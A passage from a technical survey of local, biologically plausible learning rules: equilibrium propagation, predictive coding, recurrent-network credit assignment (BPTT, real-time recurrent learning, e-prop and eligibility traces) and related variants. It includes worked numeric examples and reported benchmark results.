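Scellier and Bengio (2016), in *Equilibrium Propagation*, built a learning rule on this effect for networks whose connections run both ways with equal weights. Each neuron has a state uᵢ and a firing rate ρ(uᵢ), where ρ limits the rate to between 0 and 1. The whole network has an energy:

E = ½ Σᵢ uᵢ² − Σ Wᵢⱼ ρ(uᵢ) ρ(uⱼ) − Σᵢ bᵢ ρ(uᵢ)

The middle sum runs over pairs of connected neurons, and bᵢ is a constant input to neuron i. The energy is low when neurons with strong positive connections are active together. Each neuron lowers it simply by adding up the input from its neighbours, above and below, while its own state leaks back towards zero. Training on one example takes three steps:

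1. In the free phase, the input neurons stay fixed and the rest of the network settles. The output neurons then hold the prediction.
2. In the nudged phase, a weak force proportional to β(tᵢ − uᵢ) pulls each output neuron towards its target. The hidden neurons feel no force at first, but the disturbance spreads down from the output until the network settles in a new state close to the old one.
3. Each synapse changes in proportion to the difference between two products of firing rates:

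ΔWᵢⱼ = (η/β) [ρ(uᵢ)ρ(uⱼ) nudged − ρ(uᵢ)ρ(uⱼ) free]

The central theorem is that, as β shrinks to zero, this update follows the exact gradient of the loss at the free state. The proof uses the total energy G of the settled network, which is E plus β times the loss. The settled state is a minimum, so small changes in the neurons' states around it leave the energy unchanged to first order. G therefore changes with β at a rate equal to the loss, and with Wᵢⱼ at the rate −ρ(uᵢ)ρ(uⱼ).

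The order in which G is differentiated by β and by a weight does not matter, so the derivative of the loss with respect to the weight equals the rate at which −ρ(uᵢ)ρ(uⱼ) changes as β increases from zero. The loss depends on the whole network, but the product of the two firing rates is available at the synapse, so measuring that product at two values of β is enough to estimate the gradient. This holds for any pattern of connections, layered or not. Because the estimate is exact only in the limit as β approaches zero, Al Mubasher and Awad class equilibrium propagation among the methods that are exact only under their defining conditions.

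The rule resembles the Boltzmann machine's, which also subtracts one product of activities from another. It also resembles an older method, contrastive Hebbian learning, whose second phase fixes the outputs at their targets instead of nudging them. According to Scellier and Bengio, this can go wrong when the two phases settle into distant states, because the quantity that the rule minimises can then become negative and learning usually deteriorates. A weak nudge keeps the second state close to the first.

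Xie and Seung showed in 2003 that contrastive Hebbian learning can be equivalent to backpropagation in a layered network. Their proof needed extremely weak feedback weights, with learning rates that grow exponentially with distance from the output to compensate. Equilibrium propagation works with strong feedback and, in theory, a single learning rate.

The rule as written requires a synapse to store the product of the two firing rates from the free phase until the nudged phase ends. Scellier and Bengio point out that the synapse can instead change continuously while the network moves from the free state to the nudged state. The rate of change is the presynaptic firing rate times the speed at which the postsynaptic rate is rising or falling. If both directions of a connection follow this rule and each receives the sum of the two changes, the total change is the same as under the original rule.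 This version also reproduces experimental findings about how the timing of spikes affects synapses.

Scellier and Bengio tested the method on MNIST with one, two and three hidden layers of 500 neurons. All the networks reached 0% training error and between 2% and 3% test error. The free phase took 20 steps with one hidden layer, 100 with two and 500 with three, and the nudged phase took 4 to 8. To shorten the free phase, they stored the settled state for every training image and started from it the next time the image came up.

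The three-layer network also needed a different learning rate for each set of weights, from 0.128 at the bottom to 0.002 at the top. The theory does not require different rates, and Scellier and Bengio suspected they were needed because the network had not settled precisely enough.

### Predictive coding and its error neurons

Predictive coding began as a theory of perception, in which each level of the cortex predicts the activity of another and the mismatches travel between them. Whittington and Bogacz (2017), in *An Approximation of the Error Backpropagation Algorithm in a Predictive Coding Network*, adapted it to learning from targets. Their network has value neurons, which hold the activities of an ordinary network, and a separate error neuron for each value neuron. Written compactly, as in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*,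 the network follows three rules:

εᵢ = xᵢ − Σⱼ wᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

change in xᵢ ∝ −εᵢ + f′(xᵢ) Σₖ wₖᵢ εₖ

Δwᵢⱼ = η εᵢ f(xⱼ)

Here xᵢ is the state of value neuron i, and εᵢ is its mismatch with the prediction from the neurons j below it. The second rule moves each value neuron both towards the prediction from below and towards a value that would reduce the errors of the neurons k above it. The weight change is Hebbian, since it is the product of the activities of the two neurons that the weight connects.

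When the network makes a prediction, only the input stays fixed. All the errors fall to zero, and the value neurons end up exactly where an ordinary forward pass would put them. During learning the output value neurons stay fixed at the target as well. If the network's prediction was wrong, some mismatch has to remain, and the settling spreads it over the layers. Once nothing moves any more, the second rule gives

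εᵢ = f′(xᵢ) Σₖ wₖᵢ εₖ

which is the backpropagation recursion with ε in place of δ and the opposite sign. The two-neuron chain at β = 1 is a predictive coding network of this kind, with a hidden error of −0.4 and an output error of −0.2.

The updates match backpropagation's exactly only if the value neurons stay at their forward-pass values, and fixing the output neurons at the target generally moves them. Whittington and Bogacz identified conditions that keep the movement small. The updates are similar when the network's prediction is close to the target, and when the prediction equals the target, nothing moves and both methods leave the weights unchanged.

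The match also improves when the output error neurons divide their mismatch by a large constant, which represents the noise expected in that layer. Dividing by 100 weakens the target's influence exactly as β = 0.01 does in the chain, and a higher learning rate can compensate for the smaller errors. Whittington and Bogacz acknowledge that learning from such small errors is less plausible in a brain.

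The value of the constant also did not matter on MNIST, an easy task. A network with two hidden layers of 600 neurons reached a validation error of 1.7–1.8% with backpropagation and with predictive coding, whether the constant was 1 or 100. Predictive coding took only 20 settling steps for each update.

In *Predictive Coding Approximates Backprop along Arbitrary Computation Graphs*, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) extended predictive coding beyond layered networks to any computation built from differentiable steps. They compare the error to tension in a chain. Backpropagation puts all the tension at the end of the chain and moves it back link by link, while predictive coding lets it spread until the tension at each link equals the gradient there.

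This equality also requires what *Predictive Coding* (2021) calls the fixed prediction assumption, which is that every prediction keeps its value from the forward pass while the errors settle. In the two-neuron chain, the output prediction then stays at 2 and the output error at −1. The hidden error settles at the exact value, −2, even though the pull is at full strength. A physical network would have to store the old predictions while its value neurons changed, so it would have the same storage problem as backpropagation.

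Timing is another way to get the exact value. If h moves in steps of 0.1 times the slope of F, it goes from 1 to 0.8, 0.7, 0.65 and so on towards 0.6. The first movement, −0.2, is exactly the step size times −2, because the output has not yet changed. *Predictive Coding* notes that the first update step equals backpropagation's without the assumption. In a deeper network the error reaches each layer at a different time, so each layer's weights would have to change at the right moment.

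Millidge and colleagues found that convolutional networks trained with predictive coding were as accurate on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as the same networks trained with backpropagation. Each update took 100 to 200 settling steps, and one step takes about as much computation as a whole backward pass, so training took roughly 100 times more computation. They consider this figure misleading for parallel hardware, where all the layers can settle at once instead of waiting for a signal to pass through the others. This is fair for the activities, but the weights should change only once the errors are close to their settled values, so a form of update locking remains.

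In their 2019 review, Whittington and Bogacz describe a trade-off between the two methods. Predictive coding needs no control signal to mark the phases, but it requires a more complex architecture, with every error neuron connected to its own value neuron.

### Pushing the output all the way to the target

As β grows in the two-neuron chain, the shift in h approaches −0.5, the smallest change that removes the output error. At that limit, h is 0.5 and the output equals the target. This shift is the output error divided by the outgoing weight, whereas backpropagation multiplies the error by the weight to get −2.

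Target propagation gives each layer such a value directly by passing the target down through approximate inverses of the forward layers. Each layer learns to produce the target it receives. In the chain, the inverse of doubling is halving, so the target for h is 0.5. Real layers rarely have exact inverses, so the network has to learn approximate ones, and Millidge and colleagues point out that the result does not converge to the true gradient. Rules of this kind did even worse than random feedback in the ImageNet tests of Bartunov and colleagues.

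Dividing by the weight is not a mistake in itself, because Gauss–Newton, an established optimisation method, also scales each step by how sensitively the output responds. *Credit Assignment in Neural Networks through Deep Feedback Control* (Meulemans, 2021) presents a learning method that approximates Gauss–Newton. A feedback controller drives the network until its output matches the target, and each neuron learns from the control signal it receives. The learning rule uses only information available at the synapse at that moment, and it works with a wide range of feedback connections, which need not mirror the forward weights. Meulemans tested the method on toy problems and standard image benchmarks.

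### What the settling computes, and what it costs

For any weights in the two-neuron chain, with t as the target, the shift is

h − w₁x = β w₂ (t − w₂w₁x) / (1 + βw₂²)

This formula contains the outgoing weight, the target and the output. None of them is available at a synapse onto the hidden neuron, but settling combines them into a single number, stored as a change in that neuron's own activity. The weight update is local only because this non-local physical process has already brought the information to the neuron. Every neuron above has to take part, through connections in both directions, until the network reaches a balance. This process is the learning channel that Baldi and Sadowski's argument requires.

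The most visible drawback is time, which grows with depth, as the rise from 20 to 500 steps on MNIST showed. Scellier and Bengio expected analogue circuits to remove this drawback, since currents in a circuit reach equilibrium without any arithmetic. Researchers have since used equilibrium propagation or its variants to train networks of resistors, memristors (resistors that keep a memory of past current) and elastic materials. Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026) describe all these demonstrations as very small in scale in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*.

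Both methods also need the push to pass down through weights that match the forward ones. Scellier and Bengio call this requirement troubling from a biological perspective. In predictive coding, the two directions of a connection receive the same Hebbian change, so weights that start equal stay equal. The predictive coding networks described earlier could also learn their backward weights from a random start.

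Equilibrium propagation in its original form needs two phases, and each synapse needs a signal for which phase is under way, because the product of the two neurons' activities is added in one phase and subtracted in the other. Predictive coding can skip the subtraction because all its errors are zero in the free state. It still needs a mechanism to fix the outputs at the target and delay the weight changes until the errors have settled.

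The shifts can also fade. The exact gradient requires a weak push, which changes a much larger activity only slightly. In the chain, β = 0.0002 moves h from 1 to about 0.9996, which would be hard to detect in a noisy neuron. Depth can make this worse. If each layer moves by a tenth of the signal it receives and the weights are 1, the first disturbance to arrive ten layers down is one ten-billionth of the original. A computer that stores activities to seven digits rounds away a change that small. As Kerjan and colleagues recount, Goemaere and colleagues avoided this by having the simulation update the errors instead of the activities, which also made it more than 100 times faster.

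### Deep networks in 2025 and 2026

Until recently, most networks trained by equilibrium propagation had about five layers of weights. In *Scaling Equilibrium Propagation to Deeper Neural Network Architectures*, E P and Srinivasan (2025) trained a network with 13. They added skip connections, which bypass some layers and so shorten the path the push takes to the lower layers. Without them the loss barely changed, and more than five convolutional layers in a row slowed training without much gain in accuracy. They also raised the upper limit on a neuron's activity from 1 to 6.

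The simulation used a centred version of the method, which nudges the output once towards the target and once away from it, then averages the two estimates. In the two-neuron chain, β = 0.01 gives an estimate of −1.92 and β = −0.01 gives −2.08. Their average, −2.003, is much closer to −2 than either estimate. Each update took 120 free steps and 50 steps for each nudge, and 300 passes through the data took more than 30 hours on one graphics processor. Nudges with β between 0.1 and 0.4 worked best. At 0.8 or more the network did not learn, and at 0.0001 training became unstable.

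Kerjan and colleagues trained a predictive coding network by equilibrium propagation, using half the sum of its squared prediction errors as the energy. A single forward pass computes the network's free state, so only the nudged states need settling. They found that the best number of settling steps was the number of layers, which is just enough for the nudge to reach the bottom layer.

Their five-layer network was much less sensitive to the strength of the nudge than E P and Srinivasan's. Strengths from 0.0002 to 0.1 gave nearly the same result, probably because each nudged phase started from an exact free state rather than an approximate one.

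| Work | Network | Images | Accuracy | With backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E P and Srinivasan | 13 sets of weights, skip connections | CIFAR-10 | 93.92% | 93.78% |
| E P and Srinivasan | the same | CIFAR-100 | 71.05% | 75.12% |
| Kerjan and colleagues | 5 layers | ImageNet at 32 × 32 pixels | 40.0% | 40.2% |
| Kerjan and colleagues | 10 layers | full-size ImageNet | 66.19% | 67.65% |
| Kerjan and colleagues | 10 layers, skip connections | full-size ImageNet | 66.08% | 67.60% |

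The ten-layer network had a top-five error (the share of images whose correct class is not among the network's top five guesses) of 13.23%, against 12.20% for backpropagation. No earlier predictive coding network or equilibrium propagation experiment had used full-size ImageNet. Nudging in one randomly chosen direction for each example, instead of in both, raised the top-five error only to 14.02%. Each update then needs a single settled state, which roughly halves the running time.

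The way the target acts on the output mattered more. Predictive coding experiments usually fix the output at the target or move it part of the way there, whereas equilibrium propagation adds a loss function that the experimenter chooses. On CIFAR-100 the two approaches performed about equally well. On 32-pixel ImageNet, nudging with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, was clearly better, except when every nudge was towards the target. Moving the output directly does not in general follow the gradient of any loss, even when the movement is tiny.

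Kerjan and colleagues conclude that equilibrium propagation may be hard to scale in physical systems more because of those systems than because of the learning method. Their evidence supports this for the gradient, since shifts in activity carried a nearly exact gradient through ten layers on a hard task. But they ran everything on graphics processors, where the downward push can use exact copies of the forward weights. They also say it remains unclear whether hardware could carry out the settling efficiently.

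So far, these methods have been scaled to deeper networks and to harder tasks separately. Innocenti and colleagues trained predictive coding networks with up to 128 layers by adding scaling factors to the energy, but only on MNIST and FashionMNIST.

### Errors without negative activity

A neuron cannot fire at a negative rate. Equilibrium propagation can work within this limit because it can represent a negative error as a drop from one positive rate to a lower one. The limit is a bigger problem for predictive coding, because an error neuron with a value of −0.4 has no direct biological counterpart. A related restriction, Dale's constraint, is that each neuron either excites all its targets or inhibits all of them, so no synapse can change sign during learning.

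Abel and Ullman (2026), in *Learning in Deep Networks under Dale's Constraint*, met both restrictions by representing every signed quantity as a pair of non-negative ones. Their basic circuit takes two inputs and has two outputs:

y⁺ = max(x₁ − x₂ − θ, 0)

y⁻ = max(x₂ − x₁ − θ, 0)

The first output is active when x₁ exceeds x₂ by more than the threshold θ, and the second when x₂ exceeds x₁ by more than θ. Inhibitory neurons inside the circuit do the subtraction, and the connections between layers are all excitatory. Similarly, some cells in the retina respond to increases in light and others to decreases.

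The feedback path also uses pairs. For each unit, activity p in one feedback population strengthens the incoming synapses and activity q in the other weakens them, so that

Δwᵢⱼ = η aⱼ (pᵢ − qᵢ)

In the two-neuron chain, the output should fall by 1, which the pair (0, 1) can represent. Passing both numbers back through the outgoing weight of 2 gives (0, 2), whose difference is −2, the correct value. The pair (3, 4) would become (6, 8), with the same difference. Forward activity also switches off the feedback to inactive channels, which has the same effect as multiplying by the slope f′. Abel and Ullman prove that if the forward and feedback weights match, the difference equals the backpropagated error in every layer. Unlike equilibrium propagation, which takes the difference between one population's activity at two moments, this scheme compares two populations at the same moment and involves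 no settling.

In networks with two fully connected layers, the local rule reached 56.48% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and backpropagation in the same architecture reached 56.43%. On Tiny ImageNet, a network with five convolutional layers reached a top-1 accuracy of 42.31%. An ordinary backpropagation-trained network with the same number of channels reached 37.10%, and one with half as many reached 35.58%. The advantage probably comes from the paired channels rather than the learning rule, because the two rules performed alike on the smaller tasks.

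The scheme needs many more neurons, with four feedback channels for every forward pair. Abel and Ullman note that primate cortex has about twice as many top-down connections as bottom-up ones.

The result also depends on the initial weights. The Tiny ImageNet network started with matching forward and feedback weights. On CIFAR-10, accuracy barely fell when the weights started close to matching or the updates were noisy, but it dropped to 41.7% when the two sets of weights started nearly unrelated. Corresponding forward and feedback synapses receive the same update, so any initial gap between them remains. Kolen-Pollack learning also applies identical updates, but it closes the gap because both weights decay.

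## Recurrent networks, whose gradient at one moment depends on later events

Every rule described so far assigns credit for the response to one unchanging input. Speech, movement and most other behaviour unfold over time, and a network that handles them needs memory of earlier inputs. Recurrent networks keep this memory in connections that form loops or in neurons whose state fades gradually. A small change in a neuron's activity can then affect the network long afterwards, so the error signal for that moment depends on events that have not happened yet.

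### One leaky neuron and an input yet to arrive

Consider a single neuron that keeps half of its activity from one time step to the next and adds its weighted input:

h(t) = 0.5 h(t−1) + w x(t)

The activity starts at 0, the weight w is 1, and the inputs at the first two steps are 1 and 0. The target activity at step 3 is 0, so the loss is E = ½h(3)². The last input is either 0 or −1.

| Input at step 3 | h(1) | h(2) | h(3) | Loss | dE/dh(1) |
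|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.031 | +0.0625 |
| −1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.75 | 0.281 | −0.1875 |

A small change in h(1) halves twice by step 3, so dE/dh(1) is 0.25 × h(3). If the last input is 0, less activity at step 1 would have lowered E, but if it is −1, more activity would have.

The two cases are identical at step 1. In the earlier network with two hidden neurons, the information missing from the synapse already existed somewhere, and a fast enough connection could have delivered it. Here the information does not exist yet, so no learning channel can supply it at step 1, and the weight update has to either wait for it or rely on a prediction of it.

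### Backpropagation through time

Backpropagation through time (BPTT) waits. It treats the recurrent network as a layered one that contains a copy of the network for each time step, a construction known as unrolling. Each copy feeds the next, and all the copies have the same weights. In a network of leaky neurons, with α the fraction of its state that a neuron keeps at each step,

hᵢ(t) = α hᵢ(t−1) + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ f(hⱼ(t−1)) + xᵢ(t)

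Ordinary backpropagation in the unrolled network, with δᵢ(t) now the derivative of the loss with respect to hᵢ(t), gives

δᵢ(t) = ∂E/∂hᵢ(t) + α δᵢ(t+1) + f′(hᵢ(t)) Σₖ wₖᵢ δₖ(t+1)

dE/dwᵢⱼ = Σₜ δᵢ(t) f(hⱼ(t−1))

The term ∂E/∂hᵢ(t) is the neuron's direct effect on the loss at that step. The term with α is its effect through its own memory, and the sum over k is its effect through the neurons it feeds, as in a layered network. The errors on the right-hand side already include both kinds of effect from the following step. An error propagated back ten steps therefore combines every route that switches between memory and connections. *Traces Propagation* (2025) calls this an entanglement, because a layer cannot finish computing the spatial part of its error until it has the temporal part, which depends on later steps.

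When the single neuron's last input is −1, the errors are −0.75 at step 3, −0.375 at step 2 and −0.1875 at step 1. Each error is multiplied by the input at its step, and the products add up to a derivative for w of 0.5625.

The backward pass needs the activity of every neuron at every step, so memory grows with the number of neurons times the number of steps. Storing two seconds of activity from 1,000 neurons in one-millisecond steps takes two million numbers. *Neural network design for J function approximation in dynamic programming* describes the method as taking very little computer time, but rejects it as a model of the brain because the brain does not perform such long calculations backwards through time.

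A common compromise is to cut the sequence into short windows and run BPTT within each. Ellenberger, Haider and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Backpropagation through space, time and the brain* by training a chain of two leaky neurons to imitate another such chain. Learning stalled or diverged when the windows were too short. A longer window worked, but long windows can make gradients explode, and the smaller learning rates that prevent this slow learning.

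Running the error recursion forwards requires the right starting value. For the lone neuron, δ(t) = 0.5 δ(t+1) can be rewritten as δ(t+1) = 2 δ(t), which uses only the present. But if the starting value δ(1) is off by 0.01, the discrepancy doubles at every step and exceeds 10,000 after 20 steps. Betti and Gori (2024), in *Nature-Inspired Local Propagation*, found the same difficulty in general. They derived learning equations that use only neighbouring neurons and the present moment, and that turn into backpropagation if signals travel infinitely fast. However, the equations have the right solution only if the error variables are zero at the end of the sequence, and a forward run cannot in general be started so that it meets that condition.

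Baldi and Sadowski extend their argument about deep local learning to recurrent networks by unrolling them in time. A target for neuron i at step l appears in the derivative of every weight that can influence that neuron within l steps. A rule that reaches a minimum must therefore let each target affect every copy of those weights, which requires a learning channel through time as well as space. Their optimality result also extends, since BPTT delivers the full gradient for about one operation per weight per step. Their measure does not count the stored history or the wait until the sequence ends, and both matter in a physical network.

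### Real-time recurrent learning

Another way to connect an early cause with a late error is to carry the cause forward. Real-time recurrent learning, which Williams and Zipser introduced in 1989, keeps a running record of how strongly each neuron's state depends on each weight. For one weight wᵢⱼ, let Mₖ(t) be the derivative of hₖ(t) with respect to that weight. Then

Mₖ(t) = α Mₖ(t−1) + Σₘ wₖₘ f′(hₘ(t−1)) Mₘ(t−1), plus f(hⱼ(t−1)) if k = i

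dE/dwᵢⱼ = Σₜ Σₖ ∂E/∂hₖ(t) × Mₖ(t)

Every quantity on the right-hand side of the recursion comes from the previous step, so the network can learn while it runs, without replaying anything. If the weights change only slightly during the run, the result is very nearly the gradient that BPTT computes.

Keeping this record takes a great deal of memory and computation. With n neurons there are about n² weights, and each needs a value of M for every neuron, so the record has n³ entries. Updating one entry means summing over n neurons, which makes n⁴ operations per step. For 1,000 neurons, that is a billion stored numbers and a trillion operations per millisecond of activity. Ellenberger and colleagues point out that the record is also non-local, because it ties each synapse to neurons that may be far away.

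### When a trace at the synapse is enough

For the lone neuron, n is 1 and the whole record shrinks to a single number:

r(t) = 0.5 r(t−1) + x(t)

The quantity r is an eligibility trace, a fading record of a synapse's recent input, stored at the synapse itself. If the last input is 0, r(3) and the final error h(3) are both 0.25, and their product is 0.0625. If the last input is −1, both are −0.75, and their product is 0.5625. Each product is the exact derivative with respect to w.

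The trace works because it adds up the same products as BPTT in a different order. BPTT computes

(0.25 h(3)) x(1) + (0.5 h(3)) x(2) + h(3) x(3)

by sending h(3) back to each input, and the trace computes

h(3) × (0.25 x(1) + 0.5 x(2) + x(3))

by bringing the inputs forward to h(3). This doesn't conflict with Baldi and Sadowski's requirement. The unrolled network has three copies of w, but they are all the same physical synapse, so information about the target only has to reach it once, as long as the synapse still has a record of what it did earlier.

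A second neuron shows where this stops working. Suppose the first neuron feeds it through a weight v, with a delay of one step:

g(t) = 0.5 g(t−1) + v h(t−1)

Let the output be y = h(3) + g(3), with a target of 0 and a loss of ½y². The inputs are 1, 0 and 0. The trace at w is still 0.25 at step 3.

| v | Output y | True derivative for w | Error times trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.5625 | 0.3125 |
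| −1 | −0.75 | 0.5625 | −0.1875 |

The input at step 1 reaches the output in two ways. A quarter of it remains in the first neuron, and it also passes into the second neuron, which holds v at step 3. The trace records only what remains in the first neuron. When v is 1, the update has the right sign but is a fifth of the right size. When v is −1, the second neuron's contribution is negative and larger in magnitude than the first's, so the update has the wrong sign and increases the loss. If the output came from the second neuron alone, the first neuron would have no direct effect on the error, and w would not change.

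A second trace at w, q(t) = 0.5 q(t−1) + v r(t−1), would fix this. It equals v at step 3, and adding it to the first trace gives the exact derivative in both rows. But computing it requires the weight v, which belongs to a synapse on another cell, and in a larger network each synapse would need a trace for every neuron downstream, as in real-time recurrent learning.

### E-prop, an exact trace and an approximate signal

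Eligibility propagation, or e-prop, turns the one-neuron trace into a general learning rule and accepts the loss of the other routes. Bellec, Scherr and colleagues (2020), in *A solution to the learning dilemma for recurrent networks of spiking neurons*, proved that the gradient of a recurrent network can be written as

dE/dwᵢⱼ = Σₜ Lᵢ(t) eᵢⱼ(t)

Here eᵢⱼ(t) is an eligibility trace that depends only on the two connected neurons up to time t, and Lᵢ(t) is a learning signal for neuron i. The proof starts from BPTT and collects the terms that multiply Lᵢ(t), much as the single neuron's inputs were grouped around h(3).

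Their neurons are spiking neurons, which add up input in a leaky electrical charge, the membrane potential, and send an all-or-nothing pulse when it reaches a threshold. The output jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, so it has no usable derivative there. Bellec and colleagues use a surrogate gradient instead, a substitute ψᵢ(t) that is largest when the neuron is near its threshold and falls to zero further away. For the simplest spiking neuron, the trace is

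eᵢⱼ(t) = ψᵢ(t) × (fading count of the spikes that arrived from neuron j)

The eligibility trace of the synapse from neuron j to neuron i is large if neuron j has fired recently and neuron i is close to firing. Synapses keep traces of this general kind, for example in calcium ions and activated enzymes.

Up to this point nothing is approximate apart from the surrogate. But the exact learning signal is the full effect of a spike on the loss, including its effect through later spikes of other neurons, and this is unknown when the spike occurs. E-prop keeps only the spike's direct effect on the output neurons:

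Lᵢ(t) ≈ Σₖ Bᵢₖ (yₖ(t) − tₖ(t))

where yₖ and tₖ are the activity and target of output neuron k. The weights Bᵢₖ can be copies of the output weights, fixed random values as in direct feedback alignment, or values that change by a local rule mirroring the changes in the output weights. With copied weights and no recurrent connections, the signal is exact.

For a network of 1,000 neurons and 2,000 time steps, and ignoring constant factors, the costs compare as follows:

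| Method | Numbers stored for learning | Operations per step | Learns while running |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPTT | 2 million | 1 million | no |
| Real-time recurrent learning | 1 billion | 1 trillion | yes |
| E-prop | 1 million | 1 million | yes |

The computation e-prop needs grows in proportion to the number of synapses, as does the computation needed just to run the network. DECOLLE, the spiking network of Kaiser and colleagues, uses a trace that takes less computation.

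### How e-prop bridges a delay

The membrane potential typically fades with a time constant of 20 milliseconds, so a trace based on it alone would be useless a second later. Bellec and colleagues therefore include neurons whose firing threshold rises with each spike, then drifts back over hundreds of milliseconds or several seconds. Measurements they cite found such adaptation in about 20% of neurons in mouse visual cortex and 40% in the human frontal lobe. The threshold is part of the neuron's own state, so the trace can follow it exactly. If the threshold recovers with a time constant of two seconds, about 59% of a change in it remains after 1,050 milliseconds, while a change in the membrane potential has shrunk by a factor of more than 10²².

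They tested this on a task from experiments with rodents. The animal runs along a virtual track, sees cues on its left and right, and must later turn towards the side that had more of them. In the simulation, each trial lasts 2,250 milliseconds and the learning signal is zero until the last 150, long after the final cue. Networks with adapting neurons learned the task with all three choices of Bᵢₖ, only slightly more slowly than with BPTT. A network without adapting neurons failed even with BPTT. If the theory is right, synapses should hold their traces for longer on neurons whose firing depends on a longer stretch of their own past, which experiments could check.

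On TIMIT, a collection of sentences recorded from 630 speakers, e-prop came close to BPTT both at identifying which of 61 speech sounds is in each 10-millisecond frame and at transcribing the sequence of sounds in a whole sentence. A version of e-prop that learns from rewards multiplies the trace and the learning signal by the error in the network's prediction of future reward. This version reached a competitive score in the Atari game Pong, and in Fishing Derby, which requires more memory, it matched offline methods applied to LSTM networks, a standard recurrent design with built-in memory cells.

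Bellec and colleagues also built a network on which e-prop fails. They placed extra layers of spiking neurons between the recurrent network and its output, so that the recurrent neurons could affect the output only through other neurons, as in the two-neuron chain where the output comes from the second neuron alone. BPTT still learned the cue-counting task, but e-prop with copied output weights did not. They knew of no task on which e-prop with random feedback stays far behind BPTT, but expected such tasks to exist.

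### Memory in the outgoing synapses

A network can also hold a memory in its synapses, and then e-prop can fail without any extra layers. *Local credit assignment through short-term synaptic states in spiking networks*, by Diaz and Hesse, studies short-term plasticity, in which recent spikes temporarily change how strongly a synapse transmits. In their default model, each spike increases the share of the synapse's resources that is released, and the increase fades with a time constant of one second. With their settings, after a burst of eight spikes at 50 per second, a single spike half a second later releases about 4.6 times as much as it would have without the burst, even if the neuron stays silent in between.

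In this model, a neuron's outgoing synapses store the memory of a burst, but its incoming weights determine whether the burst happens. Credit for an incoming weight has to follow that weight's effect from the neuron's spikes to the state of its outgoing synapses, then to a later release, to another neuron, and finally to the output. E-prop's learning signal omits this route because it passes through another neuron.

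Diaz and Hesse restore it with a second trace, which follows how the state of the outgoing synapses depends on the incoming weight. The full rule is

Δwᵢⱼ = −η Σₜ (y(t) − t(t)) × (Bᵢ ēᵢⱼ(t) + G sgn(Bᵢ) r̄ᵢⱼ(t))

where y(t) and t(t) are the output and its target, ē is e-prop's trace after some smoothing, r̄ is the new one, Bᵢ is the neuron's fixed random feedback weight, and G is a constant. The new trace runs forward in time and uses only quantities that belong to the neuron. The feedback for it is cruder. The exact factor would be a sum over all the neurons that neuron i feeds, each contributing its connection weight times its output weight. The rule replaces this sum with the sign of Bᵢ and a single gain for the whole network.

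Another shortcut affects the direction of the update more. A late release affects a target neuron only if that neuron is near its threshold, but the rule uses the sending neuron's sensitivity instead of the target's. On one task, this lowered the new term's alignment with the corresponding part of the BPTT gradient from 0.67–1.00 to 0.24–0.71 over the course of training.

In delayed association, the network receives one of two cues for 50 milliseconds, waits 800 milliseconds, and then receives a burst of input that is the same for both cues. Its output must show which cue it received. For the strictest test, Diaz and Hesse gave the two cues identical input weights at the start, so no neuron preferred either cue and the network had to learn to store the cue in memory. In delayed XOR, the network receives two cues at once and must report whether they belong to the same group, so neither cue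 alone determines the answer. They also used the cue-counting task, with memory in the synapses and no adapting neurons. The table gives test accuracy for networks of 100 neurons, where 0.50 is chance.

| Task | E-prop | With the second trace | BPTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed association, identical input weights | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Delayed association, random input weights | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
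| Delayed XOR | 0.56 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cue counting | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

The controls are good evidence that the missing route is responsible. When Diaz and Hesse removed that route from BPTT's gradient, BPTT stayed at chance on delayed association with identical input weights. E-prop also stayed at chance (0.51) on this task when given the exact extra feedback without the second trace. With random input weights, some neurons happen to prefer one cue from the start, and e-prop can learn to use that accidental memory. It could do so only when its trace recorded how much each synapse had released, and accuracy dropped to 0.53 when the trace recorded just the spikes.

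The crude feedback did no harm. Before training, 53% of the random signs, weighted by importance, matched the correct ones. After 300 updates, between 92% and 98% matched, because the forward weights had come to agree with the feedback, as they do in feedback alignment.

Surprisingly, a version with exact feedback weights reached only 0.76 on delayed XOR. This seems to be partly because the rule ignores the immediate release that each spike causes; including that release raised the exact version to 0.94. When each spike weakened the outgoing synapses instead of strengthening them, the local rule beat BPTT, 0.95 to 0.89. So in these small networks, a more exact update was not always better.

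The networks had between 20 and 200 neurons, and each task had a fixed delay and a single yes-or-no answer. The gain G needs to be roughly right, and a value four times larger reduced accuracy by 0.11. Memory held in adapting neurons is also simpler to train. With it, ordinary e-prop reached 0.94 on delayed XOR without a second trace.

In a brain, the difficulty is again that a neuron's outgoing synapses are far from its incoming ones. Fast signals do travel from the axon to the cell body, but nobody knows whether they could carry the state of the outgoing synapses. Diaz and Hesse know of no direct evidence that long-term learning uses short-term synaptic states as a credit signal. On chips, the difficulty is memory, because the rule needs five stored variables per synapse.

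### Getting the learning signal to every neuron

E-prop needs a learning signal at each neuron, and the random version assumes a feedback connection to each one. *Diffusion of Neuromodulators for Temporal Credit Assignment* (Barretto-Bittar, Levina and colleagues, 2026) keeps only 10% of the possible feedback connections and lets the signal spread through the tissue, as dopamine and similar chemicals do. The neurons sit on a grid. At each step, a quarter of the signal at a neuron disappears, and the rest divides equally between that neuron and its eight neighbours. Diffusion improved e-prop on all three tasks tested and narrowed the gap to BPTT.

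A neuron without its own feedback connection therefore learns from a blend of its neighbours' errors, which may have little to do with its own effect on the output. The blend may help because it works like random feedback, giving each neuron a fairly consistent signal to which the forward weights can adapt. This is likelier than the explanation that neighbours have similar effects because the model wires nearby neurons together, since networks with random wiring benefited about as much.

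Tang and Xie (2026), in *Scalable Learning in Structured Recurrent Spiking Neural Networks without Backpropagation*, compress the error signal much further. They stack several recurrent layers, average the randomly weighted output errors over each layer, and pass the result through a small group of modulatory neurons to the synapses. According to their equations, each layer receives a single number that changes over time, which every neuron scales by its own fixed random factor. The traces are simple products of presynaptic and postsynaptic spikes, with no surrogate gradient. Tang and Xie describe the accuracy as competitive on benchmark classification tasks, but averaging removes most of the information about which output was wrong, so results on harder tasks would be informative.

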